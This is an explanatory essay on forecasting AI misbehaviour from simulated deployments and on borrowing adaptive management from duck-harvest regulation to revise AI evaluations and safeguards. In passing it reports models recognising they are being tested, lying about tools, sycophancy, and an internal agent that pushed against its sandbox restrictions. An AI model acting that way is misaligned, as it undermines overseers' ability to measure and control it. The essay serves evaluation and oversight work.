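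The advantage may be smaller for newer models that work as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% when several different models originally did the tasks. That mix of models makes the comparison with the original work inexact, but a rise of that size is a reason for caution. A commenter on the forum post suggests that unexpected events, such as tool errors or a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspect it is being tested. An imperfect simulation of an agent's tools would probably produce more such events.

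### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and many of them change something outside the conversation. A developer can't let an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems, because it might delete files the test is meant to protect. Rebuilding every outside system as it was during the original task is usually impractical.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. To make these realistic, they gave the model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation of each task. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model lacked this information and 49.5%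 of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce.

Simulating GPT-5.4 on tasks from its own deployment produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is a good sign for the simulated environment, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. The figures may also not apply to other models. For Astra, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

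### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants shared their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

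Forecasts based on WildChat were more accurate than one might expect, given that its conversations are two to three years old. An outsider could use it to tell whether a behaviour occurs tens or thousands of times per 100,000 replies, but not to detect a 50% increase. Its forecasts of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some errors are also much larger than average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar analysis on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no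 more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes some deception harder to detect. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use a public collection to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri uses artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misalignment. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary conversations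 also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a less encouraging possibility, that Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect ordinary failures. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An outsider can therefore make a forecast without a company's help but can't check it. To make checking possible, the company has to publish the real rates and explain how it measured them, or let someone like OpenAI's embedded evaluators do the comparison. WildChat's accuracy for other companies' models is unknown for the same reason. Its conversations came from ChatGPT users, and so far its forecasts have been compared with real rates only for OpenAI's models.

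### Failures too rare to forecast

The method is least useful for very rare failures, some of which could do the most harm. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would miss it about nine times in ten. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have one such failure a day on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations, and a single case would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

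Developers could simulate more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correct for the oversampling when calculating the failure rate, as Pinterest does when it samples for monitoring. This would help with failures that are rare because the situations that cause them are rare, but not with failures that depend on a new ability that no old conversation calls for. To find that second kind, developers still need people and programs that try to make the model fail, even though such tests can't produce a rate.

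### Checking the next forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble checking them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and acknowledged that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. The card also forecast what the model would produce without OpenAI's other safeguards, and OpenAI expected the rates in actual use to be lower. A lower rate in use therefore wouldn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. OpenAI would also have to measure the model's output before those safeguards acted on it.

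By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. The forecast for harassment was about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models in July. Most of the drop between the two forecasts presumably came from the new way of measuring. OpenAI said it would prioritise making fair comparisons between forecasts and outcomes possible in future system cards.

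The July card also reports a median error of 1.2 times, which is not directly comparable with the 1.5 times in the earlier study. OpenAI got the lower figure by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, so it leaves out any error from changes in how people use a new model.

OpenAI forecast that Astra would seriously misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested. A forecast that compares two models is harder to check against real use, because employees may give a more capable model harder tasks and more access. If serious flags don't fall by half, the forecast may have been wrong, or employees may have started using Astra for riskier work.

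A developer can make its forecasts easier to check by keeping the same graders and simulation software until the results are in. If it has to change them, it should run both versions on the same sample of conversations, as METR did when it replaced its testing software. It should also decide before release how large an error would require it to investigate or retest. For example, it could promise to investigate any behaviour that is more than three times as common as forecast. Under that rule, GPT-5.4's developer would have had to investigate calculator hacking, extremism and harmful emotional reliance. The real rates of the last two were 3.5 and 3.0 times the forecasts.

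## Adaptive management in ecology and resource governance

A wrong forecast is most useful if someone has already decided what to change in response. Ecologists developed adaptive management in the 1970s as a way of doing this, because governments have to manage fisheries long before anyone understands them.

Every year a fisheries agency sets a limit on how many fish people may catch. The best limit depends on how many young fish the stock would produce if it were larger or smaller, and old records can't show this if the stock has always been about the same size. Suppose a fleet has kept a stock near 100,000 tonnes for 30 years. Nobody knows whether 200,000 tonnes would produce twice as many young or hardly any more, and another 30 years at 100,000 tonnes wouldn't reveal it. The agency could find out by cutting the catch and letting the stock grow. The catch limit would then be an experiment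 as well as a policy, and fishing crews would lose income because of it.

The ecologist C. S. Holling set out a method for such cases in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), which he edited. That year, Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn connected the method to the mathematics of optimal decisions, and Walters developed it further in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

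### The cycle

Adaptive management works in a repeating cycle:

1. Agree on objectives that are precise enough to measure results against.
2. List the possible actions.
3. Write down rival models of how the system responds to those actions, and give each model a weight that reflects how much you trust it.
4. Use each model to predict what each action would do.
5. Choose the action with the best expected result, counting each model's prediction in proportion to its weight.
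6. Monitor what happens.
7. Raise the weights of the models that predicted well and lower the others.
8. Make the next decision with the new weights.

Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, complain that people use the term "adaptive management" for almost anything, from routine monitoring to political compromise. They distinguish it from trial and error and from monitoring followed by adjustment. An agency that cuts the catch after a bad year and then sees the stock recover can't tell whether the cut worked or the weather improved, so it knows no more than before about what to do after the next bad year. If it had written down what each explanation predicted, it could have used the size and timing of the recovery to judge which explanation fit better.

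The method also needs a decision that comes up repeatedly, since otherwise nobody can use what they learn. And evidence must be able to reduce the uncertainty. For example, an agency can learn how fish respond to a dry year, but not which years will be dry.

### Updating the weights

Nichols, Kendall and Boomer (2019), in *Accumulating evidence in ecology*, give the rule for changing the weights, which is Bayes' theorem. If wᵢ is a model's old weight and Lᵢ is the likelihood of the new data under that model, its new weight is

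wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …)

Each new weight is the old weight times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose hunters have just had a generous duck season and managers have two models of its effects. Model A counts every duck shot as an extra death and predicts 8.0 million ducks next spring. Model B assumes many of those ducks would have died anyway and predicts 9.0 million. Both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 million, and the managers start by trusting the models equally. In spring, they count 8.7 million ducks.

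If errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihoods are proportional to

- model A: exp[−(8.7 − 8.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)] = 0.375
- model B: exp[−(8.7 − 9.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)] = 0.835

Model A's new weight is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.835) = 0.31, and model B's is 0.69. One count is not enough to decide between the models, but if four more counts favoured model B as strongly, its weight would reach about 98%.

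The weights matter because they can change the decision. Suppose a strict hunting policy would give hunters 50 million ducks over the coming decades, whichever model is right. A generous policy would give them 80 million if model B is right but only 10 million if model A is, because the population would collapse. With equal weights, the generous policy has an expected harvest of 45 million, so the managers should choose the strict one. With weights of 0.31 and 0.69, the generous policy's expected harvest rises to about 58 million, and they should switch. (They might still prefer the strict policy if they care more about avoiding a collapse than about the average, which is why the objectives have to come first.)

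### Passive and active forms

In passive adaptive management, managers choose the action that looks best given the current weights on the models and learn what they can from the result. In active adaptive management, they also count the value of learning, so they may choose an action that looks slightly worse because it will better distinguish between the models.

The passive form can get stuck on the worse policy. If the managers in the example had started with a strict season, hunters would have killed few ducks, and the two models would have made similar predictions. Model A might have predicted 8.9 million ducks and model B 9.1 million. Even a count of exactly 9.1 million would have moved the weights only from 0.50 each to 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. The managers would have kept choosing strict seasons and might have taken decades to discover that the generous policy was better.

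Experimenting can reduce the harvest, though. With equal weights, the managers expect 50 million ducks from the strict policy. If they could learn for certain which model was right before choosing, they would expect 65 million, the average of 50 and 80. Certainty would therefore add 15 million ducks, and an experiment that reduces the harvest by more than that can't be worthwhile. A real experiment would add less because it leaves some doubt. A generous season held only to test the models could also do lasting damage if model A is right, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit from the knowledge.

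*A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (Koons, Riecke and colleagues, 2022) points out another weakness of passive adaptive management. Managers tend to allow more hunting when ducks are plentiful, so the effects of hunting get mixed up with the effects of crowding. An experiment could separate them by allowing heavy hunting in some years or places when the usual rule wouldn't.

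### How the United States sets its duck seasons

The best-known example of adaptive management is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States, where people had argued for decades about how much hunting reduces duck populations. The argument mattered because international treaties put protecting the birds ahead of providing hunting (Nichols, Johnson and Williams, 1995, *Managing North American Waterfowl in the Face of Uncertainty*).

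In 1995 the federal agency responsible for migratory birds began using the method to set hunting limits. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes how it works. For mallards in the middle of the continent, the objective is the largest total harvest over the long term, which requires keeping the population healthy. The agency chooses between a closed season and three open ones:

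| Season | Days (Mississippi Flyway) | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share of adult male mallards shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 11.1% |

The original programme had four models, one for each combination of answers to two disputed questions. The first was whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or replace them, and the second was whether reproduction falls steeply or only slightly as the population grows. Each model started with a weight of 25%.

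Every spring, crews count ducks from the air. They also count ponds, because ducks breed better when the prairies are wet. Hunters report numbered bands from the birds they shoot, which helps the agency estimate the share of ducks killed. The agency used to set the autumn hunting season after seeing that spring's count, but it now decides about a year ahead.

A computer works out the best hunting season for every combination of duck and pond numbers, and the agency publishes the results as a table. For the 2025 season, with 5 million ponds and a liberal season the year before, the table prescribed a closed season at 4 million mallards, a restrictive one at 4.25 to 4.75 million, a moderate one at 5 million and a liberal one at 5.25 million or more. The 2024 count was 6.61 million, so the 2025 season was liberal. Anyone can see in advance which season a given count will lead to, which leaves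 much less room for argument once the count is in.

### What the duck programme learned

*Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011) reports that by 2007 the weights had shifted in favour of the models in which hunting deaths add to natural ones and crowding only weakly affects reproduction. This made the harvest policy more conservative than in the early years.

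Koons and colleagues report that by 2019 the two models with a strong crowding effect had almost no weight left. The older dispute about hunting was much less settled, with 72% of the weight on the model in which hunting deaths add to natural deaths and 28% on its rival. Over 24 years, the programme had shifted the weights on that question about as much as a single count did in the invented example.

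One likely reason is that the agency chose a liberal season every year from 1998 to 2023, so it had no recent experience of how mallards fare under the other options. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* warns that comparing models has little practical value if they predict the same outcomes. Slow learning isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, Johnson and Kendall (2002) compared the programme's passive approach with an optimal active one and expected it to do nearly as well, given the programme's models, objectives and hunting options. If the population is large enough for a liberal season under any plausible model, knowing which model is right won't change the decision.

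The programme learned more from a smaller change. In 2002 the agency let moderate and liberal seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later, expecting this to raise the share of mallards shot by about 15%. After two decades of data, it estimated the increase at about 4%, with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. The agency cautions that a reliable answer would need an experiment in which some areas kept the old dates.

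Koons and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the four models. They found that the models' forecasts for 1996 to 2019 were no better than assuming each year's population would equal the previous year's, which requires no knowledge of hunting or reproduction. That assumption gave about the same typical error as the top-weighted model and less than a sixth of its bias, meaning its tendency to err in one direction.

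The update rule alone can't reveal this problem because it compares the models only with each other. If the count in the invented example had been 6.5 million, model A would have received more than 99.9% of the weight despite being off by 1.5 million ducks, because model B was off by 2.5 million. Koons and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a simple forecast as a benchmark and replacing the models if they can't predict better than it does. They also note that the support for the idea that hunting deaths add to natural deaths may be an artefact, since none of the four models allowed natural deaths to rise with crowding.

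In 2022 the agency replaced the four models with a single one that uses each year's data to estimate how far hunting deaths add to natural deaths. The estimate can fall anywhere between the two old positions and can change if conditions do. Replacing the models doesn't settle whether the new one forecasts better than the assumption of no change, but the agency could check this in the same way.

The mallard count fell under the programme from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2023, with liberal hunting seasons throughout, but this doesn't show that hunting caused the decline. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with close ties to hunters, reports that scientists on its panel blamed drought and lost wetlands and thought current hunting had far less effect. This fits a finding by Koons and colleagues that a forecast that started from the current population and added an effect of wetlands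 had even less bias than the forecast of no change.

### Questioning the objective, then the institution

Johnson and Pine divide learning into three loops. In single-loop learning, managers change their actions in response to results. In double-loop learning, they also reconsider the objectives and assumptions behind those actions. Triple-loop learning also changes the institutions that make the decisions.

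The yearly choice of a duck season is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning began when managers realised that maximising the harvest was a poor stand-in for what people wanted from the programme, which was for hunters to take part and enjoy it. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, had already called unresolved value judgements the greatest threat to the programme. Better data could not have settled these judgements, because even with a model's estimate of how many more ducks would be killed in a longer season, people still have to decide whether the longer season is worth it.

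The change of objective raises the question of whether the programme is choosing among the right actions. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says in *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) that small yearly changes to season lengths and daily limits leave hunter participation unchanged. If participation is the goal, the programme has spent three decades optimising a decision that may hardly affect it. Managers might do more by improving access to land or restoring wetlands, neither of which is among the programme's options.

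Other parts of the programme have changed their objectives with less difficulty. The general season on the Atlantic coast depended on eastern mallards until 2019, when it switched to four other kinds of duck, with a target of 98% of the largest possible harvest. The target for scaup, a type of diving duck, is 95%, partly so that some hunting can continue when numbers are low. Giving up a few percent of the harvest makes seasons more predictable for hunters, a benefit not counted when the only objective is the largest harvest.

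Triple-loop learning has mostly not happened. A 2012 revision of the North American Waterfowl Management Plan called for managing hunting and habitat together, but different authorities still run them. According to Johnson and Pine, working groups have met and new bodies have formed to connect the two, but there has been no fundamental restructuring. The agency did change its procedure in August 2026. It had been making a new federal rule every year, publishing the final version an average of seven days before the season opened. It replaced this with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if its decision rules call for a change. The change should save a lot of work, but the agency will still decide on harvests every year by the same biological methods, and habitat is still managed separately.

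Despite these limits, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, credit the programme with reducing the long-running conflict over hunting rules. Several of them helped to build or run it, so they aren't neutral judges, but a procedure that has lasted 30 years among people who used to fight every season probably has some merit.

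### The general record

Most attempts at adaptive management have gone much worse. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997), Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Only seven led to large management experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), he examined more than 100 attempts and judged most of them failures because no experimental programme started. The few that did start had serious problems with monitoring.

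Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer reached a similar conclusion from the published literature in *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013). Of the 1,336 articles they found, only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. These figures probably understate what happened in the field, since some agencies may have learned a good deal without publishing it. But when a project publishes no data, outsiders cannot check whether its managers learned anything.

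The Missouri River Recovery Program shows how a well-supported effort can still meet resistance. After decades of lawsuits and legislative fights over the river, Congress authorised a committee through which federal agencies, states, tribes and private groups could advise on recovering endangered species. Johnson and Pine say the committee gave more people a voice and brought economic concerns into the planning. An independent scientific review also built enough trust for recommendations on adaptive management to move forward. But some participants were also working outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do.

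A better model of the river wouldn't have stopped the opponents. People who expect to lose from a decision have little reason to accept a process that might lead to it, especially if they can block the result by lobbying or suing. Johnson and Pine conclude that participation is necessary, but that a programme also needs clear authority and trusted technical advice.

### Why institutions avoid learning

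Johnson and Pine argue that what institutions reward is a deeper cause of these failures than poor models or thin monitoring, the usual explanations. Officials who state predictions in public risk being publicly wrong, and changing course on new evidence seems to admit that the earlier decision was a mistake. Officials who follow procedure and hide uncertainty are safer and more likely to be promoted, so over time the people in charge tend to be those least suited to running an experiment.

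One example is smallmouth bass, a non-native fish that may establish itself below Glen Canyon Dam in the Grand Canyon. Officials under pressure to act quickly may want scientists to predict how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it, but nobody can answer either question with confidence. Officials could instead write down several possible answers, decide what monitoring they would need to distinguish between them, and commit in advance to a response for each. That would be more honest, but it would leave officials responsible for the uncertainty, which they can pass on to the expert when they rely on a single expert prediction.

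This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Johnson and Pine's article is a commentary based on their own experience and earlier studies, with no new data. Nearly every government agency has similar incentives, so they can't alone explain why the duck programme survived when so many others didn't. Part of the answer may be that the programme's officials couldn't put off the decision. Until 2026, federal hunting rules expired at the end of each season, and nobody could legally hunt without new ones. The agency also had decades of counts to start from and a short list of options.

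Johnson and Pine want agencies to reward managers who revise a decision on good evidence. They also want agencies to record each cycle's objectives, models, monitoring methods, actions and results, with the reasons for any changes, so that knowledge isn't lost when staff leave. A dedicated decision analyst with no stake in the outcome should keep the work moving from planning to action, they argue. Researchers often fill this role informally, but they may steer the process towards the policy they prefer. Johnson and Pine think scientists should predict what each option would do without recommending one, because a recommendation always includes a judgement about what matters.

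### Deciding whether the method fits

Some programmes fail because adaptive management was the wrong method for the problem. Johnson and Pine adapt seven screening questions from a US government guide, and would use another method if the answer to any of them is no. The duck programme does well on most of them:

| Question | Duck hunting |
|---|---|
| Does the decision maker have legal authority over the problem? | Yes, under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act |
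| Does the decision recur? | Yes, every year |
| Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives? | Partly; they agreed on harvest, but not on everything they value |
| Is there a limited list of possible actions? | Yes, four kinds of season |
| Can scientists build plausible models and say what is uncertain? | Yes, though the original models forecast no better than "same as last year" |
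| Can monitoring guide decisions and test predictions? | Usually, though the pandemic stopped the 2020 mallard survey and disrupted the next |
| Can later decisions change in response to what people learn? | Yes, though the mallard season has stayed liberal since 1998 |

The question about compromise would probably have been the hardest for the Missouri River. Managers can settle disagreements about what an action will do by turning each side's view into a model and comparing the models' predictions with counts. More counts won't resolve disagreements about what people want, so managers need to negotiate or use a method that makes the trade-offs explicit. Many disputes involve both, and people sometimes argue about the biology because it is more respectable than arguing about their interests.

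A strict pass mark could exclude some useful programmes, as the duck programme's "partly" shows. But answering the questions takes far less time than years of monitoring that changes no decision. Johnson and Pine would have agencies answer them in writing, and a senior manager sign off on the reasons, before calling anything adaptive management.

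## Revising evaluations and safeguards by what was learned

Whenever a model, its users or its tests change, an AI evaluation team must decide whether to revise its evaluations and safeguards. Adaptive management suits recurring decisions like this, but a team can easily adopt the name without the method. Johnson and Pine describe a restoration programme that is labelled adaptive although nobody has written down rival hypotheses or decided what a surprising result would change. Years later, its staff have plenty of data but have learned nothing. The same could happen at a company that counts flagged replies every week without deciding how it will use the counts.

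### A procedure for an evaluation team

The ecologists' cycle turns into a fairly short procedure:

1. State the surprise as a number, and name the decision that depends on it.
2. Write down at least two explanations that call for different responses, and say how much you trust each one.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts for the tests you could run.
4. Choose the test whose predictions differ most for its cost.
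5. Before running it, write down what each possible result will change and who will make the change.
6. Run the test, update the weights and act.
7. Record what happened, including whether the response worked.

If two explanations call for the same response, the team doesn't need to find out which is right. Explanations often come from reading conversations that went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to study how users respond to a chatbot, both to detect that it did something wrong and to diagnose the problem. Such a diagnosis is a good source of hypotheses, but the team still has to test them.

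### A rate that has doubled

Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and over the next month flagged misbehaviour rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Either the update changed the model, or users are now making requests that the model has always handled badly, in which case undoing the update won't help.

Rerunning the launch tests probably won't help either, because the updated model has already passed them. A better test is to run a deployment simulation of the current model on 100,000 conversations from before the update. The model should misbehave about 10 times if only the users changed, and about 20 times if the update caused the increase.

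The team finds 18 cases. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent rare events, the odds in favour of the update are

(e⁻²⁰ × 20¹⁸) / (e⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁸) = 2¹⁸ × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 12 to 1

If the team trusted both explanations equally at the start, it should now be about 92% confident that the update is to blame.

The team should have decided what to do with each possible result before it saw the 18 cases. Suppose that leaving a harmful update in place does ten times as much damage as needlessly withdrawing a harmless one. Then the company should withdraw the update if there is more than a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, that it is to blame. Twelve cases leave a 16% chance and eleven leave 8.5%, so the plan might be:

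| Cases found | Odds | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | At least 10 to 1 that the users changed | Keep the update, add the new kinds of request to the tests, and build a safeguard for them |
| 12 to 17 | Less than 10 to 1 either way | Withdraw the update for now and replay another 100,000 conversations |
| 18 or more | At least 10 to 1 that the update is to blame | Withdraw the update, find the fault, and add a test for it that can block a launch |

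Whichever explanation is right, the test has about a 70% chance of favouring it by at least 10 to 1, and at most about a 2% chance of favouring the wrong one that strongly.

### What the calculation assumes

The 92% applies only if one of the two explanations is right. The grader might have become stricter, or the users might have started making new requests that only the updated model handles badly. A second test, in which the previous model answers recent conversations, would separate all four possibilities:

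| Explanation | Current model on old conversations | Previous model on recent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The users changed | 10 | 20 |
| The update changed the model | 20 | 10 |
| New requests expose a fault in the update | 10 | 10 |
| The grader became stricter | 20 | 20 |

The first test alone can't distinguish a bad update from a stricter grader. If the company no longer has the previous model, it can at least regrade that model's stored replies with today's grader. If the rate for those replies is now 20 instead of 10, the grader has changed.

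The replay also has to match the real product, and differences between the two were the main weakness of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. If only half of the misbehaviour shows up in the replay software, an update that doubled the rate will produce only 10 cases, and the team will wrongly blame the users. The team can check for this by running the previous model on the old conversations in the same software, which should produce about 10 cases if the replay is accurate.

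The Poisson formula assumes that cases are independent. If flagged replies always came in pairs, perhaps because people were copying each other's prompts, 18 flags would be only nine independent cases, and the odds would fall to about 3.5 to 1.

The formula also treats the rates of 10 and 20 as exact. If each came from a single sample of 100,000 replies, allowing for their uncertainty would reduce the odds to about 3 to 1. With a million graded replies from each period, the odds would be about 9 to 1. To get a reliable answer from the replay, a team therefore needs good monitoring data from before the surprise.

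### Staged release as an experiment

The company could have avoided much of this work by first giving the update to a random 1% of its users. If users in general start asking for different things, that group and the other users will change in the same way, so any difference between their rates must come from the update or from chance.

Suppose the chatbot sends 10 million replies a day, so the test group gets 100,000. After five days, the company should expect about 50 flags in that group if the update is harmless and 100 if it doubles the rate. A harmful update would cause about 50 extra bad replies in those five days, compared with 5,000 if everyone had received it.

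A staged release reveals only what the company measures, though. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that people liked the new version, but it didn't measure flattery. Five days is also too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, and 500,000 replies are too few to catch very rare ones.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends setting criteria in advance for when software should automatically expand a release or roll it back. It covers canary releases, in which a small share of users get the new version, and shadow releases, in which the new version handles real requests but users don't see its answers. The survey notes that strict release rules also delay useful updates, and suggests stricter rules for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

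Simulation can catch simple faults before customers encounter them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes less than ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the software for reading tool calls. Nubank still relies on live evaluation for deployment decisions because the simulation doesn't reproduce real use perfectly.

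Some staged releases are meant to give defenders a head start rather than to serve as experiments. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to analyze a release in which defenders get a new model first and attackers stay one generation behind. It finds that the benefit depends on the gap in ability between the two generations, not on how capable the new model is. Its main example is Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Such a release may protect the public well, but it is poor evidence of how the public would use the model, because security teams aren't a random sample of users.

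A limited release can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated. OpenAI gave some of its staff an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. thezvi quotes the company as saying it then saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI had trained the model to keep going, and the model applied the same persistence to its sandbox's restrictions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action separately. It later restored access under continued monitoring.

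OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the tests measured something real. But OpenAI also strengthened the model's training and safeguards in the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to revise the test, which is enough if the system is safe and only the test was faulty. Otherwise the company has to change the system or limit what people can do with it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the options into five groups:

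- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or keeping access only for an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far an agent can act alone
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or turning off tools
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

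A company can combine these safeguards to fit the threat. A filter suits dangerous biological designs, since one output can be enough to do harm, while a frequency limit suits disinformation, where the damage depends more on volume.

In one hypothetical case, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and AI agents that used to stall suddenly become useful. Someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later after identifying the attackers. In another case, a competitor's model leaks, and people use it to write attacks faster than the company can block them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers but withdraws its model completely, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

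O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare to respond quickly by setting triggers, deciding who has the authority to act, writing the right to restrict access into contracts, and arranging fallback systems for customers. Some restrictions should start automatically when a failure could spread faster than people can respond.

Withdrawal also gets harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. If a hospital relies on a model, withdrawing the model without a fallback could lead to patients' deaths.

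A company that withdraws an update, tightens a filter and bans a group of users on the same day may stop the harm, but it won't know which change worked. In an emergency it should still do all three. Afterward, it can lift the restrictions one at a time for a random share of users to find out which ones it needs.

### Replacing a test without losing comparability

When a team revises a test, it has to keep the old and new scores comparable. It can do this by running both versions on the same models, as METR did when it changed its tasks.

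Suppose three older models followed 1%, 2% and 4% of the planted instructions in the coding assistant's old test, and 3%, 6% and 12% in a new version that also hides instructions in web pages. The new test is about three times as hard, so 6% on it is comparable to 2% on the old one. Without this comparison, the company might think a new model that scored 6% on the new test was three times as dangerous as a predecessor that scored 2% on the old one.

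If the three models had instead scored 6%, 3% and 5% on the new test, no single conversion would work. The two versions would be measuring different things, and the company should start a new series of scores and keep running the old test alongside the new one for a while.

The comparison needs plenty of trials, since 1% of 300 trials is only three cases. Errors also build up over repeated revisions. If each conversion is typically off by 10%, four in a row will typically be off by about 20%. Running the same few models on every new version of the evaluation would let the team compare each version directly with the first.

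When only the grader has changed, regrading is much easier. Williams and colleagues used recalculated scores for GPT-5 on the Challenging Prompts because OpenAI had changed the graders since the model's original system card.

Linking test scores to rates in real use is harder. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the test and q is the rate in production. Each line rested on only three models. Two points already determine a line, so just one was left to show whether the relationship held. The models used for linking also need to differ on the test, as they didn't for extremism, which is a reason to keep some weak ones.

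### Proposals for adaptive governance of AI

Several researchers have proposed bringing adaptive methods to AI, mostly for governments. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want permanent government committees that regularly invite outside experts to review technical progress and recommend changes. Laws would include scheduled revisions and a faster way to adopt the committees' recommendations. They argue that the EU AI Act should have specified what would lead lawmakers to reconsider its definition of systemic risk, which relies on a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Better algorithms could produce an equally capable model with much less computing.

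Reuel and Undheim also acknowledge that fast revision can leave loopholes, shorten analysis, make it hard for companies to plan, and give industry more chances to influence the rules. They suggest outside reviews, fixed periods for deeper analysis, published timetables, and transition periods in which both old and new rules are valid.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw explicitly on adaptive management. They examined four prominent frameworks, including the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework. All four could be revised, but none specified what information would trigger a revision. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every case and regulators may need discretion.

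Leaving the threshold open is reasonable for a law meant to last for years, but it seems wrong for an evaluation team, because discretion lets a product team explain away a bad result. Such a law could still require each developer to write down a threshold before testing.

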